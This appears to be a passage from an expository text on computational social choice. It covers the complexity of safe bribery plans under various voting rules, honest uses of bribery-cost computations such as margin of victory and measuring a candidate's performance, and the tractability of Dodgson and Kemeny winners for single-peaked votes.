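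A plan is safe if c wins when every bribed voter obeys and, when some disobey, the result is never worse for the briber than the original one. In the example, a safe plan also needs only six payments. If the briber pays five of b's supporters and one of a's, c beats a by 10 votes to 9 when all obey. No matter who disobeys, a keeps at least 9 votes and b has at most 8, so b cannot win.

Under plurality and veto, finding a safe plan is in P even when voters have different prices. For k-approval, Borda, Copeland and maximin, even checking whether a given plan is safe is coNP-complete if the briber can rewrite whole votes. The number of ways paid voters can obey or disobey grows from 64 with six voters to about 10¹² with 40. In shift bribery, a voter may also move the briber's favourite up only part of the way. Checking safety is then in P for k-approval but still coNP-complete for Borda, Copeland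 and maximin. All these problems are in P if the number of candidates is fixed.

This hardness protects elections only against cautious attackers. A briber willing to risk a worse result can skip the safety check and solve the ordinary bribery problem.

### When hardness is a cost

The same algorithms also have honest uses, and hardness is a drawback for those uses. Faliszewski and his co-authors mention party chairs and campaign managers who want to use their resources well. Election auditors need to compute the margin of victory.

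Elkind and colleagues use the cost of bribery to measure how well a candidate did. In their example, a professor ranks job applicants on several criteria. One applicant could easily improve her rating on a mathematics website but would find it hard to publish more papers. She can use the minimum-cost shift bribery to decide where to put her effort, and its cost indicates how close she came to getting the job.

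In the five-voter election under Borda, the scores are 11 for b, 10 for a, 6 for p and 3 for c. At unit prices, b needs no swaps to win, a needs one, p needs four and c needs five. By this measure, c did almost as well as p, despite having half as many points. c can win by passing b in v5 and both a and b in v3 and v4, which leaves a, b and c tied at 8. Four swaps would give c only 7 of the 30 points, which is below the average of 7.5, so another candidate would have more.

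Computing this measure under Borda is NP-complete for arbitrary votes but in P for single-peaked ones. Single-peaked votes also make some voting rules easier to use. Brandt and colleagues show that finding the winner under Dodgson's or Kemeny's rule, which is normally NP-hard, is in P when the votes are single-peaked. With an odd number of such voters, both rules elect the median voter's favourite.
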